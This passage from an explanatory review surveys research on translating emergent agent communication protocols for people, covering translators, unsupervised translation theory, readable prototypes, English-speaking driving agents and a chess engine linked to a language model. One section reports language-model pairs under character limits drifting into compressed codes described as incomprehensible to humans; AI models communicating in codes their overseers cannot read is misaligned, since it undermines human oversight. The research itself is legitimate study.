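The outgoing translator learns from the recordings in which the member to be replaced is speaking. It receives the observation and the frozen agent's message, and has to predict what that member really said:

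$$T_{\text{out}} = \arg\min_{T} \sum_{(o^s,\, m)} \text{CE}\big(m,\; T(o^s, m')\big).$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the translator assigns to the correct message. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

The incoming translator learns from the recordings in which the same member is listening. It receives what the listener saw and heard, and has to predict the counterpart:

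$$T_{\text{in}} = \arg\min_{T} \sum_{(o^r,\, m,\, m')} \text{CE}\big(m',\; T(o^r, m)\big).$$

The two translators need not be inverses, since two members of a group can use a different code in each direction. The finished newcomer consists of the frozen agent and both translators. It sends $T_{\text{out}}(o, \pi^c(o))$, and when it receives $m$, it moves according to $\pi^e(o, T_{\text{in}}(o, m))$.

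Suppose that in a driving game, each driver knows only the other's goal. The group sends message 12 when the listener's goal is in the north, while the frozen agent's old community used message 5. In one recording, the speaker saw that the listener's goal was in the north and sent 12. Given the same observation, the frozen agent produces 5. If the frozen agent will replace the listener, the incoming translator learns from this recording to turn 12 into 5. If it will replace the speaker, the outgoing translator learns to turn 5 into 12.

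Later, in a real game, a partner sends the newcomer a 12. The incoming translator turns it into a 5, and the frozen agent drives north, choosing five times a second whether to turn or accelerate. It learned all of this steering in self-play. A clone would have to learn from the recordings which control to use when it receives a 12 at each position, heading and speed.

The incoming translator never uses the listener's recorded action, so a listener who acts clumsily in the recordings does not affect it. But both translators pair messages by situation, as direct translation does, without checking that the paired messages produce the same belief. They can therefore make the same errors as direct translation when the two communities talk about different things.

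### A small grid with good and bad recordings

Cope and McBurney first compared the two methods on a 5×5 grid, where three agents each have to reach a goal square. An agent can't see its own goal until it is within one tile of it, but it knows where another agent's goal is to within one tile. According to the preprint, Cope and McBurney deduct a point per step for every agent that hasn't arrived, add a point for each arrival, and stop the game after ten steps. The agents choose from five messages.

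With recordings of 100 episodes, translation and cloning both did as well as the original team. Start and goal positions were spread evenly over the grid, so the recordings showed how to continue from any square a clone might reach by mistake.

Cope and McBurney then kept only the records in which the agent to be replaced was in one of the first two columns. Cloning scored significantly worse, but translation's score stayed the same. The frozen agent had trained on the whole grid during self-play, and the translators evidently still worked in columns for which they had no examples. That makes sense if a message means much the same thing wherever the listener is on the grid.

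### Driving with few recordings and with a pit

The driving game has two cars on a continuous plane and eight possible goals. Each driver sees both cars and the other's goal, and can send one of 16 messages. One version has a circular pit in the middle, and the team receives a large penalty for each car inside it.

Without the pit, Cope and McBurney varied the number of recorded episodes from 10 to 1,000. With very few recordings, translation did well and was clearly ahead of cloning, but cloning overtook it as the number grew. They don't say why, but one likely reason is that a clone with enough examples can copy the group's messages and movements directly, while the translated agent has to fit everything it hears into a different community's vocabulary.

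The pit reversed the result. Even with 1,000 episodes, which had been enough for cloning to win without the pit, cloning lost a large share of its reward, while translation was barely affected. Maps of the trained drivers' positions show that they avoid the middle when there is a pit, so a clone that strays into it has hardly any recorded examples of how to get out. The frozen agent had incurred the penalty itself during self-play and had learned to avoid it.

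Cloning is therefore the better choice when recordings are plentiful and cover the situations the newcomer will face. Recordings of people seldom meet both conditions, especially for dangerous situations, which people avoid. But for translation to work in those situations, the simulation has to include the danger. If the pit had existed only in the target group's world, the frozen agent would have had no reason to avoid it.

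For each version of the driving game, Cope and McBurney trained two communities, according to the preprint's appendix. Each served in turn as the target group, while the other supplied the frozen agent. Both had the same training method, network design and number of messages, so their protocols may have differed in little more than what each number meant. That is the easiest kind of difference to translate. This limits how far the results extend to people, who differ from a frozen agent in more than the labels they use.

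### Messages made from key presses

Cope and McBurney also tested the method with a person. They first recorded human communication by having one person drive both cars at once, using the W, A and D keys for one car and the arrow keys for the other. This person could see the whole game, including both goals. They slowed the game to two frames per second to make this manageable, and collected 70 episodes.

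The driver sent no messages, so Cope and McBurney constructed them. They assumed that each car had been following direct instructions from the other. If the second car turned clockwise, they recorded that the first car had sent "turn clockwise". They removed the moments when the driver wasn't pressing a movement key for both cars, since it was hard to press two keys at exactly the same time. They then doubled the data from 70 to 140 episodes by swapping the roles of the two cars. The version published at the IJCAI conference shortens this account and doesn't mention the doubling.

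In the test, a person drove one car and saw the eight possible goals but not which one was right. A partner sent one of three instructions: "Accelerate", "Turn Clockwise" or "Turn Anti-Clockwise". In each episode the program picked the partner at random from a translated agent, a clone and an agent that sent random messages, without telling the player which it was. The program updated the message only every half second, because more frequent changes would have revealed the random agent.

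Only the translated agent helped players find the goal faster. With the clone, players took about as long as with random messages. This fits the results with artificial groups, where cloning also did worse than translation when there were few recordings. To send good instructions, a clone has to learn how to direct another player's movements from just 70 episodes. The frozen agent's messages already carried information about where its partner should go, so the translator only had to turn them into one of three commands.

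In Cope and McBurney's experiment, a live person read and acted on the agent's messages, whereas Andreas and colleagues used replayed games. But the evidence is thin. Cope and McBurney apparently played the game themselves, since the caption to their results says "when we played this game", and they don't report how many people took part. The player couldn't tell in advance which partner was sending messages, but anyone who helped build the system would know the three commands and what good advice looks like.

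The person in the trial also never sent a message, so nobody tested whether the frozen agent could understand one. The "human" protocol came from a rule the researchers chose, applied to someone who knew both goals and had no need to communicate. Real drivers might say "your goal is behind you" or "wait, let me go first", and no key press corresponds to either. The trial shows that a translator can turn an emergent protocol into simple steering commands that a person can follow, but nobody has tested whether it can learn how people talk while driving.

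### When the speaker's view is missing

The method depends on $o^s$, the speaker's observation. Without it, there is no way to tell what the frozen agent would have said, so neither translator has anything to learn from. This observation is easy to log for artificial agents but often unavailable for people. A recording of two drivers talking by radio, for example, contains their words and perhaps their movements, but not what each driver was looking at.

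Before they developed the translator, Cope and McBurney worked on this problem in *Joining the Conversation* (2023), a theoretical paper first presented at a workshop in 2022. They imagine a speaker with a shopping list and a map of the supermarket, who writes a note for a shopper. An observer sees the note and the shopper's route but not the route the speaker intended. If the note is confusing, the shopper takes a detour, and an observer who assumes the speaker always writes perfect notes has to conclude that the speaker intended the detour.

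Their solution is to look for a route that is close to the one the shopper took but would have made sense as a plan. If $\tau_i$ is the actual route, $V(\tau)$ the reward for a candidate route and $d$ the distance between two routes, the best guess at the intention is

$$\hat{\tau} = \arg\max_{\tau} \big( V(\tau) - \alpha\, d(\tau, \tau_i) \big).$$

The number $\alpha$ represents how well the observer thinks the speaker communicates. Suppose the shopper's route was worth 5 and another route, at distance 1 from it, was worth 8. With $\alpha = 1$, the second route scores 7, which is more than 5, so the observer treats the note as unclear. With $\alpha = 4$, it scores 4, which is less than 5, so the observer concludes that the shopper did what the speaker wanted. The paper contains no experiments.

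The 2024 method avoids such guesswork by requiring access to the speaker's observations. In a follow-up, *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025), Cope and McBurney concede that this access puts the learner in a privileged position, and they return to inferring what the learner can't see.

The idea is that actions reveal goals. On a 4×4 grid, a speaker who knows the goal sends a message, and the listener then moves right, right and up. If the listener wastes no steps, the goal must be in one of the two right-hand columns and above the bottom row, which leaves 6 of the 16 squares. Recordings with the same message but different movements leave other sets of squares, and the goal must be in all of them.

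The learned version uses a trained player and a model of how the game unfolds, and keeps both frozen. A third network, the decoder, takes the message and the recorded actions and predicts the goal and the listener's starting square. The program simulates the game from that prediction and compares the trained player's moves with the recorded ones. Training then adjusts the decoder so that the moves match. On a 5×5 grid, the decoder found the exact goal for 12 of the 25 locations. Its prediction was always one step away for another 12 and two steps away for the last.

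Errors of one step might not ruin a translator, since the speakers in the 2024 gridworld knew their partners' goals only to within a tile. But Cope and McBurney made decoding easy by giving each goal its own fixed message and recording moves from the same trained player that the decoder used to test its guesses. People take detours, change their minds and have habits that no trained player shares. Cope and McBurney call the results preliminary and leave combining the decoder with the translator to future work.

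### "Go up" and "go to tile 9"

Even with perfect recordings, the frozen agent's protocol must be able to express the information that the group conveys. The 2025 paper gives an example of how this can fail. One speaker guides a listener with directions such as "Go Up!" and needs four distinct messages. Another names the destination, as in "Go to tile 9!", and needs 25. Both protocols can be optimal, but four messages can't be mapped one-to-one to 25.

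The translator's task depends on which side uses which system. If the group names tiles and the frozen agent understands directions, the incoming translator can use the listener's position to turn "tile 9" into "up" without losing anything the agent needs for its next move. If the group gives directions and the frozen agent expects a tile, "up" fits every tile above the listener, so the translator can only pick the most likely one. The agent may then move sideways towards the wrong tile, though the translator can choose again when the next message arrives.

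Self-play doesn't prevent this, because it rewards any protocol that works within the training community. The frozen agent might also lack a message for something the group often mentions. If its own community never needed to warn of an obstacle, the translator would have to express the warning with a message that means something else. More recordings wouldn't help, because the frozen agent would have to learn the missing message in training.

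One way around the frozen agent's vocabulary is to do without a second protocol. In *Communicating in Emergent Language with an Induced Morphological Phrasebook*, Boldt and Mortensen (2026) built rule-based agents that talk to neural ones using a phrasebook. The phrasebook lists message fragments and their meanings, which an algorithm extracts from the neural agents' messages. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) describes this extraction step, called *morpheme induction*. The lists in that paper pair number sequences with concepts, such as "27 27" with yellow. Some fragments are ambiguous. For example, "32" is paired with triangle in one entry and with ellipse in another.

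The phrasebook agents communicated effectively with the neural agents whose language they had borrowed. A person can also read and check a phrasebook, which is much harder with a neural translator. But extracting a phrasebook requires messages paired with their meanings, the same kind of information that the speaker's observations provide in Cope and McBurney's recordings. By removing parts of their algorithms, Boldt and Mortensen also found that repetition and the order of fragments convey meaning in these languages, so a translator for longer messages can't work fragment by fragment. This wasn't a problem in the 2024 experiments, because each message was a single symbol.

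## Can an invented protocol be translated without paired examples, or kept readable?

Cope and McBurney's translators and Boldt and Mortensen's phrasebook both need a record of what each message was about. Sometimes only the messages are available. Researchers have tried to work out the meanings from patterns in the messages alone, and have also trained agents to produce messages that people can read from the start.

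### Working out a dictionary from patterns

Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, ask when the first approach can succeed. Their theory is motivated by whale communication, but they illustrate it with Welsh. A reader who knows no Welsh has three sentences about which animals eat which: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". The reader also knows, in English, that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, and sharks eat sharks.

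"Bwytaodd" occurs in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind, so it should mean "shark". Then "eog", which a shark eats, has to mean "salmon", and "bennog" has to mean "herring". The reader worked this out without any translated sentences, by finding the one dictionary that makes all three sentences true.

In general, let $f_\theta$ be a candidate translator, $x_1, \dots, x_m$ the untranslated texts, and $\rho(y)$ the plausibility of an English text $y$ according to, say, a language model. The method picks the candidate whose translations are the most plausible overall:

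$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{1}{\rho(f_\theta(x_i))}.$$

Translating without paired examples works if wrong translators tend to produce nonsense. Language models are good at detecting nonsense. GPT-3, for example, rated a calf nursing from its mother as more than 1,000 times as likely as a calf nursing from its father.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove how much text the method needs in two simplified models of language. In one, a fraction $\alpha$ of all possible texts is nonsense and never occurs in either language, while the remaining texts are equally plausible. Suppose a wrong translator gets a share $\varepsilon$ of texts wrong. Each mistake has roughly a chance $\alpha$ of landing on nonsense, which would expose the translator. It therefore survives $m$ texts with probability of about $(1-\alpha)^{\varepsilon m} \approx e^{-\alpha \varepsilon m}$. With $|\Theta|$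 candidates, fewer than one bad translator should survive once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\ln|\Theta| / (\alpha m)$. The theorem has the same form:

$$\text{error} = O\!\left(\frac{\ln |\Theta|}{\alpha \, \min(m, |T|)}\right),$$

where $|T|$ is the number of different texts in the source language. Ignoring the constant factor, a million candidates, 10,000 texts and $\alpha = 0.1$ give an error of about 1.4%.

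The other model resembles the Welsh example. Its texts state relations between things, and each thing takes part in $d$ relations on average. Let $\alpha$ measure how much the two languages agree about the facts, and let $n$ be the number of things that can be named in English. Part of the error bound is proportional to $\log n / (\alpha^2 d)$, and collecting more text doesn't reduce this part. For example, if two animals eat the same prey and have the same predators, more sentences about eating won't tell them apart. A richer language, with more relations per thing, can make up for less agreement.

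Both results assume that the correct translator is among the candidates and that no two source texts have the same translation. The experiments used only synthetic languages, including one that described relations among nine things.

Many invented protocols are too simple to translate without paired examples. Suppose agents have one message each for goals in the north, south, east and west, and all four goals are equally common. All 24 possible dictionaries are then equally plausible, so the messages alone can't show which is right. The 16 messages in Cope and McBurney's driving game allow about $2 \times 10^{13}$ dictionaries, a number whose natural logarithm is about 31. If each message counts as a text, the bound on the error rate is at least 3.8 even with unlimited recordings, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Whole conversations would provide more evidence,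 provided that the order of their messages follows patterns also found in English descriptions of driving.

### Captions for an invented language

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried the idea on protocols from *referential games*, in which a sender describes a photograph in six symbols from a vocabulary of 64 and a receiver has to pick that photograph out of ten. They call their work the first attempt to translate such a protocol without parallel data. Unlike Andreas and colleagues, they also withheld the situation behind each message from the translator.

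The translator starts as a language model trained on ordinary English. Levy and colleagues then train it further on the agents' messages, so that it represents English words and invented symbols in the same space. Next, they train it on two tasks. In *denoising*, the model restores a sentence in which some words have been shuffled, dropped or blanked out. In *back-translation*, it translates an English sentence into the protocol and back, and is rewarded for recovering the original. It does the same with messages, translating them into English and back.

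The English data consists of captions that people wrote for the same collection of photographs. No caption is matched with a message, but it helps considerably that both sets of texts cover the same subjects. A team of driving agents wouldn't come with thousands of human descriptions of the same drives.

Levy and colleagues varied the nine wrong photographs, or distractors. They scored translations from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human caption, and counted the best match among five captions.

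| Game | Distractors when the target is a giraffe | Receiver's accuracy | Symbols used | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-category | one photograph from each of nine other categories | 78% | 66% | 9.21 |
| Category | other photographs with giraffes | 71% | 56% | 7.41 |
| Random | any photographs | 80% | 68% | 6.85 |
| Supercategory | photographs with animals, such as cows | 77% | 73% | 6.08 |

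Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, so the translator did find something in the trained agents' messages. The same system scored 5.65 on real Chinese captions, even though it had fewer of them to learn from.

Levy and colleagues conclude that varied meanings help. In the inter-category game, the agents have to tell different kinds of things apart, which pushes their messages towards concepts that people also name. In the category game, every photograph contains a giraffe, so a symbol for "giraffe" would be useless. Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents use camera angle, background and object size instead. Such messages are harder to interpret, but they are also simple and predictable, which may be why they still got the second-best score.

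The evidence for this is thin. The game with random photographs also used varied images but scored no better than the category game, so the conclusion rests mostly on the inter-category game's higher score, and each game had three trained protocols. The supercategory game produced the most varied messages and the worst translations. This result doesn't support the theory of Goldwasser and colleagues, though it doesn't refute it either, because they measure richness differently.

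Levy and colleagues scored these translations as text, by comparing them with captions and by using a program that rates how well a text fits a picture. Nobody used the translations to cooperate. On the program's scale, messages from untrained agents scored 0.15, the best translations 0.19 and real captions 0.29. The translations often get the scene right and the details wrong. Even in a selection of the best-scoring translations, a message about a woman on a tennis court became "A man on a court with a tennis racket". When translating from Chinese, the system turned two zebras into a herd of elephants. A person reading such a fluent sentence cannot tell which words came from the message and which the translator added.

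Levy and colleagues propose that future work test a translator by translating a message into English and back, then checking whether the receiver still picks the right photograph. This would show whether translation preserves the information the receiver needs, but not whether a person reading the English would understand the message correctly. For example, a translator that always swapped "zebra" and "elephant" in both directions would pass the test.

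Each translator also works for only one protocol. Translation quality on the same photographs was uncorrelated between training runs, and each translator took about 48 hours to train.

If the properties of each picture are known, a simpler program can show what the messages leave out. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) describes one that groups messages by a property, such as shape, and looks for positions where the symbol stays the same. In one protocol for pictures of two shapes, only three of the ten positions varied, and none of them conveyed how the shapes were arranged. A fluent translator would probably have supplied an arrangement anyway. But the program needs the labels that Levy and colleagues set out to avoid, and it works poorly when each message stands for one whole concept.

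### Teaching the agents human words

The other approach is to change the protocol while the agents are still learning. This gives up the main attraction of a translation layer, which is that the agent can stay frozen.

*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) describes an early attempt to keep an invented protocol readable. It used a referential game with two pictures and a vocabulary of 100 symbols. The sender spent half its training playing the game and the other half learning to label pictures with 100 ordinary English names. Both tasks shared part of the network, which was meant to encourage the sender to use the names in the game too.

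With the labels, the agents still reached full coordination, and the sender's symbols matched human categories better. To measure this match, researchers group objects by the symbol the sender uses most often for each, then calculate the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. This share, called *purity*, was 70% with the labels and 41% in a comparable run without them.

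When the target was something the sender had learned to name, the sender used the correct name only 47% of the time. Guessing would give 1%, so the labels had a large effect. Still, a person who took the word literally would have been misled more than half the time. The wrong names didn't affect the receiver, because it had learned how the sender used each symbol.

Lazaridou and colleagues then asked people to take the receiver's place. They saw the sender's word and chose between two pictures, which mostly showed none of the 100 named things. They were right in 68% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The test used only pairs that the trained receiver had got right. Some words worked by association. All ten people who saw "dolphin" chose a stretch of sea, and eight out of ten matched "fence" with a patch of land.

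### Fewer messages, arranged by meaning

Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, tried to make an invented protocol with no human words easier for people to learn. They restricted agents to a small set of message vectors, called *prototypes*, and penalised them for exceeding a message budget.

In one game on a 9×9 grid, a lost child sends its location to a parent, who goes looking for it. The trained agents used nine tokens, called prototypes, one for each patch of the grid. Similar prototypes tended to stand for nearby patches. Karten and colleagues compared them with arbitrary codes that lacked this structure. In the human trial, people saw the prototypes laid out on a plane, with similar ones close together. The arbitrary codes appeared at random positions in the same layout. Nobody explained the tokens, so the 76 participants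 had to learn what they meant over 20 games as the child and 20 as the parent.

Teams with prototypes found the child in 12.74 steps on average, against 13.64 with arbitrary codes. Nearly all of the benefit came when the person played the child and sent the message (13.09 steps against 14.54). When the person played the parent and had to read the agent's message, Karten and colleagues found no significant difference. So prototypes made it easier for people to send messages in the protocol, but there's no good evidence that they made the agent's messages easier to understand.

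The second trial put a person in one car at a junction with five to nine agent-driven cars, none of which could see the others. A "ghost" program interpreted the tokens for the person. It used records of where agents had been when they sent each token, and put warning triangles where another car might be. The program is again a translation layer, and it displays roughly what Andreas and colleagues would call the listener's belief.

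The 126 participants were divided into three groups by how often their partners sent messages. They got through the junction without a crash in 74.6% of games with constant messages, 80.1% with messages about half of the time, and 79.1% with messages about 30% of the time. The group that received messages about half of the time decided fastest, in 0.98 seconds compared with 1.12 for the group that received them constantly. Karten and colleagues interpret the faster decisions as a sign of lower mental effort.

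Agent-only teams showed the opposite pattern. At the harder of two junctions, they succeeded 99.7% of the time with unrestricted vectors, 95.9% with prototypes, 94.7% with prototypes and a budget of half the messages, and 93.1% with a budget of 30%. Prototypes lowered success by about four points, and the budget lowered it by up to three more. The budget evidently helped when the driver was human. It is unknown whether the prototypes also helped, because no group of human drivers had partners that used unrestricted vectors.

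### Cars that talk in English

Language models offer a shortcut because they start with a language that people share. *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to drive simulated cars. Every half second of simulated time, each car gets a written description of what it can see, then produces a driving command and an English message to the others.

Although the cars spoke English, without practice they often failed to mention what the others needed to know, and they didn't always act on messages that made sense. CoopReflect therefore adds a debriefing after episodes that fail because of poor cooperation. The cars review the moments before the failure, one proposes a strategy for everyone, and the others respond in turn. Each car then writes a summary that becomes part of its instructions for later episodes, while the model's parameters stay the same.

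The table gives the share of cars that reached their goal in time without a collision. In the first three situations, one car can see a danger that is hidden from another, and in the last three the cars must agree on who goes first.

| Situation | Best silent method | Talking, no practice | Talking, after debriefing | Neural messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking with a blocked view | 4% | 4% | 94% | 91% |
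| Red light | 7% | 39% | 93% | 81% |
| Left turn | 36% | 14% | 92% | 81% |
| Overtaking by agreement | 37% | 12% | 96% | – |
| Highway merge | 84% | 33% | 93% | – |
| Highway exit | 67% | 47% | 81% | – |

The benefit of communicating is clearest when one car lacks information that only another can provide. On the highway, cars that learned from their own mistakes without communicating merged nearly as well as cars that communicated. The communicating cars did better at the exit, but results varied so much between runs that this lead is uncertain.

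The last column comes from Coopernaut, an earlier system whose cars exchange the internal outputs of a neural network. Cui and colleagues caution that its results aren't directly comparable with those for English messages, although English seems to perform no worse. Coopernaut has to interpret raw laser scans, while the language models get accurate text from the simulator.

The models took about ten seconds to make each decision, though decisions were needed every half second. Cui and colleagues then trained a much smaller model to imitate the successful drives, which cut the time to between 0.14 and 0.45 seconds and kept success rates between 83% and 100%. But its messages about hidden dangers average 220 to 300 characters, or roughly 40 to 50 words, and a new one can arrive every half second, which is too fast for any driver to follow. Short signals would suit a person better, and some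 of the debriefed cars did settle on ones such as "hold" and "go" because the models had trouble with complex messages. Cui and colleagues haven't tested the system with human drivers.

An agent that only has to understand English can be much smaller. Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), describe a policy that receives each English message as a short list of numbers. A language model first writes many phrasings of the messages a partner might send, and an encoder learns to compress each phrasing into 2 numbers for one game and 32 for another. They then train the policy with the encoded message as an extra input, so no language model has to run during play.

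In a game about landing a spacecraft, the messages warn of danger zones that the policy can't see. The average score was −3.36 with messages and −7.40 without. In a driving game, the messages indicate which side a merging car is coming from, and the average score was 18.17 with them and 13.98 without. The policy also handled wordings that were not in its training data. But the partner was a script that never made a mistake, and no people took part.

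### When plain English is too long

Agents that start with English may stop using it. In *GLOSSOGEN*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models treat a fictional alien. One model had information about the symptoms and could act, while the other had information about the treatments. Each character they sent used up a second of the available time. In some runs, the models could also discuss the previous round without using up any time.

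With 2,000 characters per round, the models spoke English and succeeded about 92% of the time. With 150 characters and no discussion, they mostly failed. With 150 characters and discussion, some pairs invented codes. A pair of GPT-5.4 models sent "@L12gA" to mean a gentle 12-second tone at all six faces of the alien, starting on the left, and succeeded in 33% of rounds. A pair of Sonnet 4.6 models sent abbreviated English, "Gentle tone simul all 6 faces 12s left 1st. Fade.", and never succeeded. Most rounds with 150 characters failed even with discussion, but English was hardly an option at that length.

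Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured the drift from English by *perplexity*, which is higher when a language model trained on English predicts a text less accurately. Average perplexity rose from 320 with the large budget and no discussion to 1,700 with the small budget and discussion. The models had a reason to be brief and a chance to agree on abbreviations, but nothing in the task rewarded secrecy.

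Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call the codes incomprehensible to humans, but they report no test with human readers, and perplexity measures only how unlike English the codes are. They tested newcomers by replacing one model after 14 rounds with another that had seen up to ten rounds of messages and actions but none of the discussions. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, though some codes were much harder to learn than others. Newcomers also asked about codes they didn't know, with messages such as "P7?". Llama 3.3, a weaker model that never invented a code, learned to use some of Sonnet's.

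## Can a language model stand between a game-playing agent and people?

Unlike the language models that treated the alien, a chess engine can't start from English. It plays better than any person but can't explain its moves, while language models can discuss chess at length but play much worse than engines. One arrangement is to have the engine judge positions and a language model talk to people. The language model then serves as a translation layer, and it can write sentences beyond a fixed inventory.

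The language model usually reads a printout of the engine's best moves and their scores. *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this printout leaves out. It introduces LLAMIA, a system in which the language model also reads the engine's internal state.

### Thirty-two tokens from a chess engine

The engine is a version of Lc0, a neural network with 15 layers. For each position $s$, its second-last layer produces a list of 1,024 numbers, $G(s)$, that reflects the engine's assessment of the position. A language model reads text as tokens and represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. LLAMIA uses a small three-layer network $H$ to turn the engine's numbers into 32 extra embeddings:

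$$z = H(G(s)) \in \mathbb{R}^{32 \times e},$$

where $e$ is the length of an ordinary embedding in that language model. The 32 extra tokens correspond to no words, but the language model can draw on them as it writes, just as it draws on the text in front of it. It also decides when to consult the engine. It can try out a move, consult the engine about the new position, and then take the move back.

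Training has two stages, and the engine stays frozen in both. In the first, the language model is frozen too, so training changes only $H$. The language model receives a question, such as which move is best, along with the 32 tokens for a position. Training adjusts $H$ until the language model's answers match the engine's. S I and colleagues used 5 million positions for this stage, which needs no human labels.

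In the second stage, $H$ and the language model learn together by reinforcement learning. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and a program gives each attempt a score $R$. Training then makes the words of an attempt more or less likely according to

$$\hat{A} = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the average score of the eight attempts and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.1, an attempt that scores 0.7 gets a value of 2 and becomes more likely, while one that scores 0.4 gets −1 and becomes less likely.

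The translation layer here consists of $H$ and a retrained language model with up to 14 billion parameters, almost sixty times as many as the frozen engine's 240 million. A layer that large could easily learn to do the job without the engine, so the controls matter a great deal.

The main control, LLAMIA-Verb, has the same language model, engine, training data and rewards as LLAMIA, but receives the engine's output only as text. Each engine reply is about 150 tokens long and lists the top moves with their probabilities and values. LLAMIA receives the same text plus the 32 extra tokens.

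### How much the printout loses

The systems had to predict which move a player of a given strength made, rank puzzles by difficulty and by how interesting people found them, and write commentary. The puzzle score is a rank correlation with ratings from players on the website Lichess; 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The language model GPT-4o scored the commentary from 0 to 1. All the systems in the table use the same 14-billion-parameter language model.

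| What the language model receives | Human moves matched | Puzzle difficulty | Puzzle interest | Commentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No engine | 34% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 32 tokens from a general board encoder | 39% | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Engine's text, no further training | 39% | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Engine's text (LLAMIA-Verb) | 45% | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Engine's state, no reinforcement learning | 51% | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
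| Engine's state and text (LLAMIA) | 53% | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The gap is largest for puzzle interest, at 0.52 against 0.08. S I and colleagues explain that interest depends on how the engine spreads its probabilities and values over all possible moves, most of which the printout omits. The gap is smallest for human moves, presumably because people often play one of the engine's top few moves. A larger language model doesn't make up for the missing information. LLAMIA with 4 billion parameters scored 0.38 on interest, well above the text version with 14 billion.

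S I and colleagues call the gap a "verbalization debt" and treat it as a limit of language itself. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it compares the engine's state with one short summary. A program could print the probability and value of every legal move, and it is an open question whether that longer printout would close the gap. This seems the obvious next test for puzzle interest, where the proposed explanation for the gap is that the summary lacks those numbers.

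Several other controls indicate that the gain comes from the engine's state. The general board encoder also fills 32 slots and is trained the same way, but it scores about as badly on interest as the system with no engine, so the extra capacity alone doesn't help. When S I and colleagues removed the text and kept only the 32 tokens, the model still scored 0.52 on interest and 0.73 on commentary, though it occasionally lost track of the board. When a much weaker engine replaced the original, the commentary score fell from 0.75 to 0.52.

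They also replaced some of the 32 tokens with tokens from unrelated positions. Replacing four lowered interest from 0.52 to 0.46 and commentary to 0.70. Replacing eight lowered interest to 0.38 and commentary to 0.63. This resembles the scrambling check for whether a translation layer has become the policy, and LLAMIA seems to depend on the engine. But they retrained the model with the scrambled tokens each time, so the test shows how much the intact tokens help during training. A stricter test would scramble them only after training.

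One control result is hard to reconcile with the explanation for puzzle interest. A small network trained directly on the engine's 1,024 numbers scored −0.07, no better than guessing, and the language model without an engine scored 0.07. Neither source seems to provide a usable signal alone, yet together they scored 0.52. The language model may have learned what people enjoy in a puzzle but be unable to detect those qualities without the engine, though the study doesn't show this.

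The commentary scores have a different problem, because GPT-4o both assigned them and supplied the reward during training. Part of the gap between 0.75 and 0.40 may reflect how well each system learned to produce commentary that GPT-4o rates highly. But LLAMIA also scores higher, by 58.0 to 33.2, on a metric that counts word sequences shared with human commentary.

The two versions also used the engine differently. LLAMIA-Verb adopted the engine's top recommendation in 62% to 76% of episodes, depending on the task. When writing commentary, LLAMIA most often tried a move, consulted the engine about the result, and compared the two positions. When predicting human moves, it most often consulted the engine and then chose a different move, which makes sense because people often miss the best move.

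LLAMIA is not clearly better than specialised programs at predicting human moves. Allie, a program trained on 93 million human games, matched 55% of moves on the standard test, against LLAMIA's 53%. On unusual games, such as those between grandmasters or with little time left, Allie matched 45%. The paper gives LLAMIA's score on these games as 49% in one table and 57% in another, so LLAMIA was ahead by an uncertain margin.

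S I and colleagues also found the advantage over text in the board game Go, where they connected a different frozen engine and trained on only 8,000 positions. At 14 billion parameters, the version that read the engine's state matched 48% of moves by mid-level amateurs and 50% by strong ones, while the text version matched 36% and 39%.

### What twelve chess players made of it

S I and colleagues then recruited 14 skilled players from university chess clubs and kept the 12 who could tell bots from people in at least 14 of 20 recorded clips. In the first study, they watched replays of ten moves, five by each side, and said which side was the AI. They correctly identified LLAMIA 39% of the time and LLAMIA-Verb 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Each player watched only ten clips, split among LLAMIA, LLAMIA-Verb and games between people. With so few judgments, 39% may not differ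 from guessing, but the difference between the two systems is large.

The paper describes training data of 500,000 positions paired with the move a person played, and LLAMIA's reward depended on predicting that move. The paper nevertheless states that LLAMIA got no supervision from human moves, which would make this result more surprising than it is. The comparison with LLAMIA-Verb still holds because both models trained on the same moves.

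In the second study, the players read commentary by both systems on 15 positions, without knowing which system had written which. They preferred LLAMIA's in 72% of the 180 judgments and had no preference in 10%. On a five-point scale, they gave LLAMIA 4.3 for accuracy and 4.2 for insight, against 3.2 and 2.5 for LLAMIA-Verb, the text version. One player described LLAMIA-Verb's commentary as correctly saying that White is better without explaining why.

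None of this tested coordination. The players watched clips and read comments, but nobody used the language model to choose moves together with the engine. Passing as human is also a doubtful goal for a partner. A person who consults an engine presumably wants the engine's analysis, which a convincing imitation of a club player might leave out. The evidence from joint play comes from older systems with weaker language models.

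### Requests in a kitchen

*LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a partner for an extended version of Overcooked in which people can type or speak to the agent. The paper first appeared in 2023, and the agent uses language models from that time, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

The difficulty is that players act about three times a second, and a capable language model took several seconds to respond. The system therefore splits the work among three parts:

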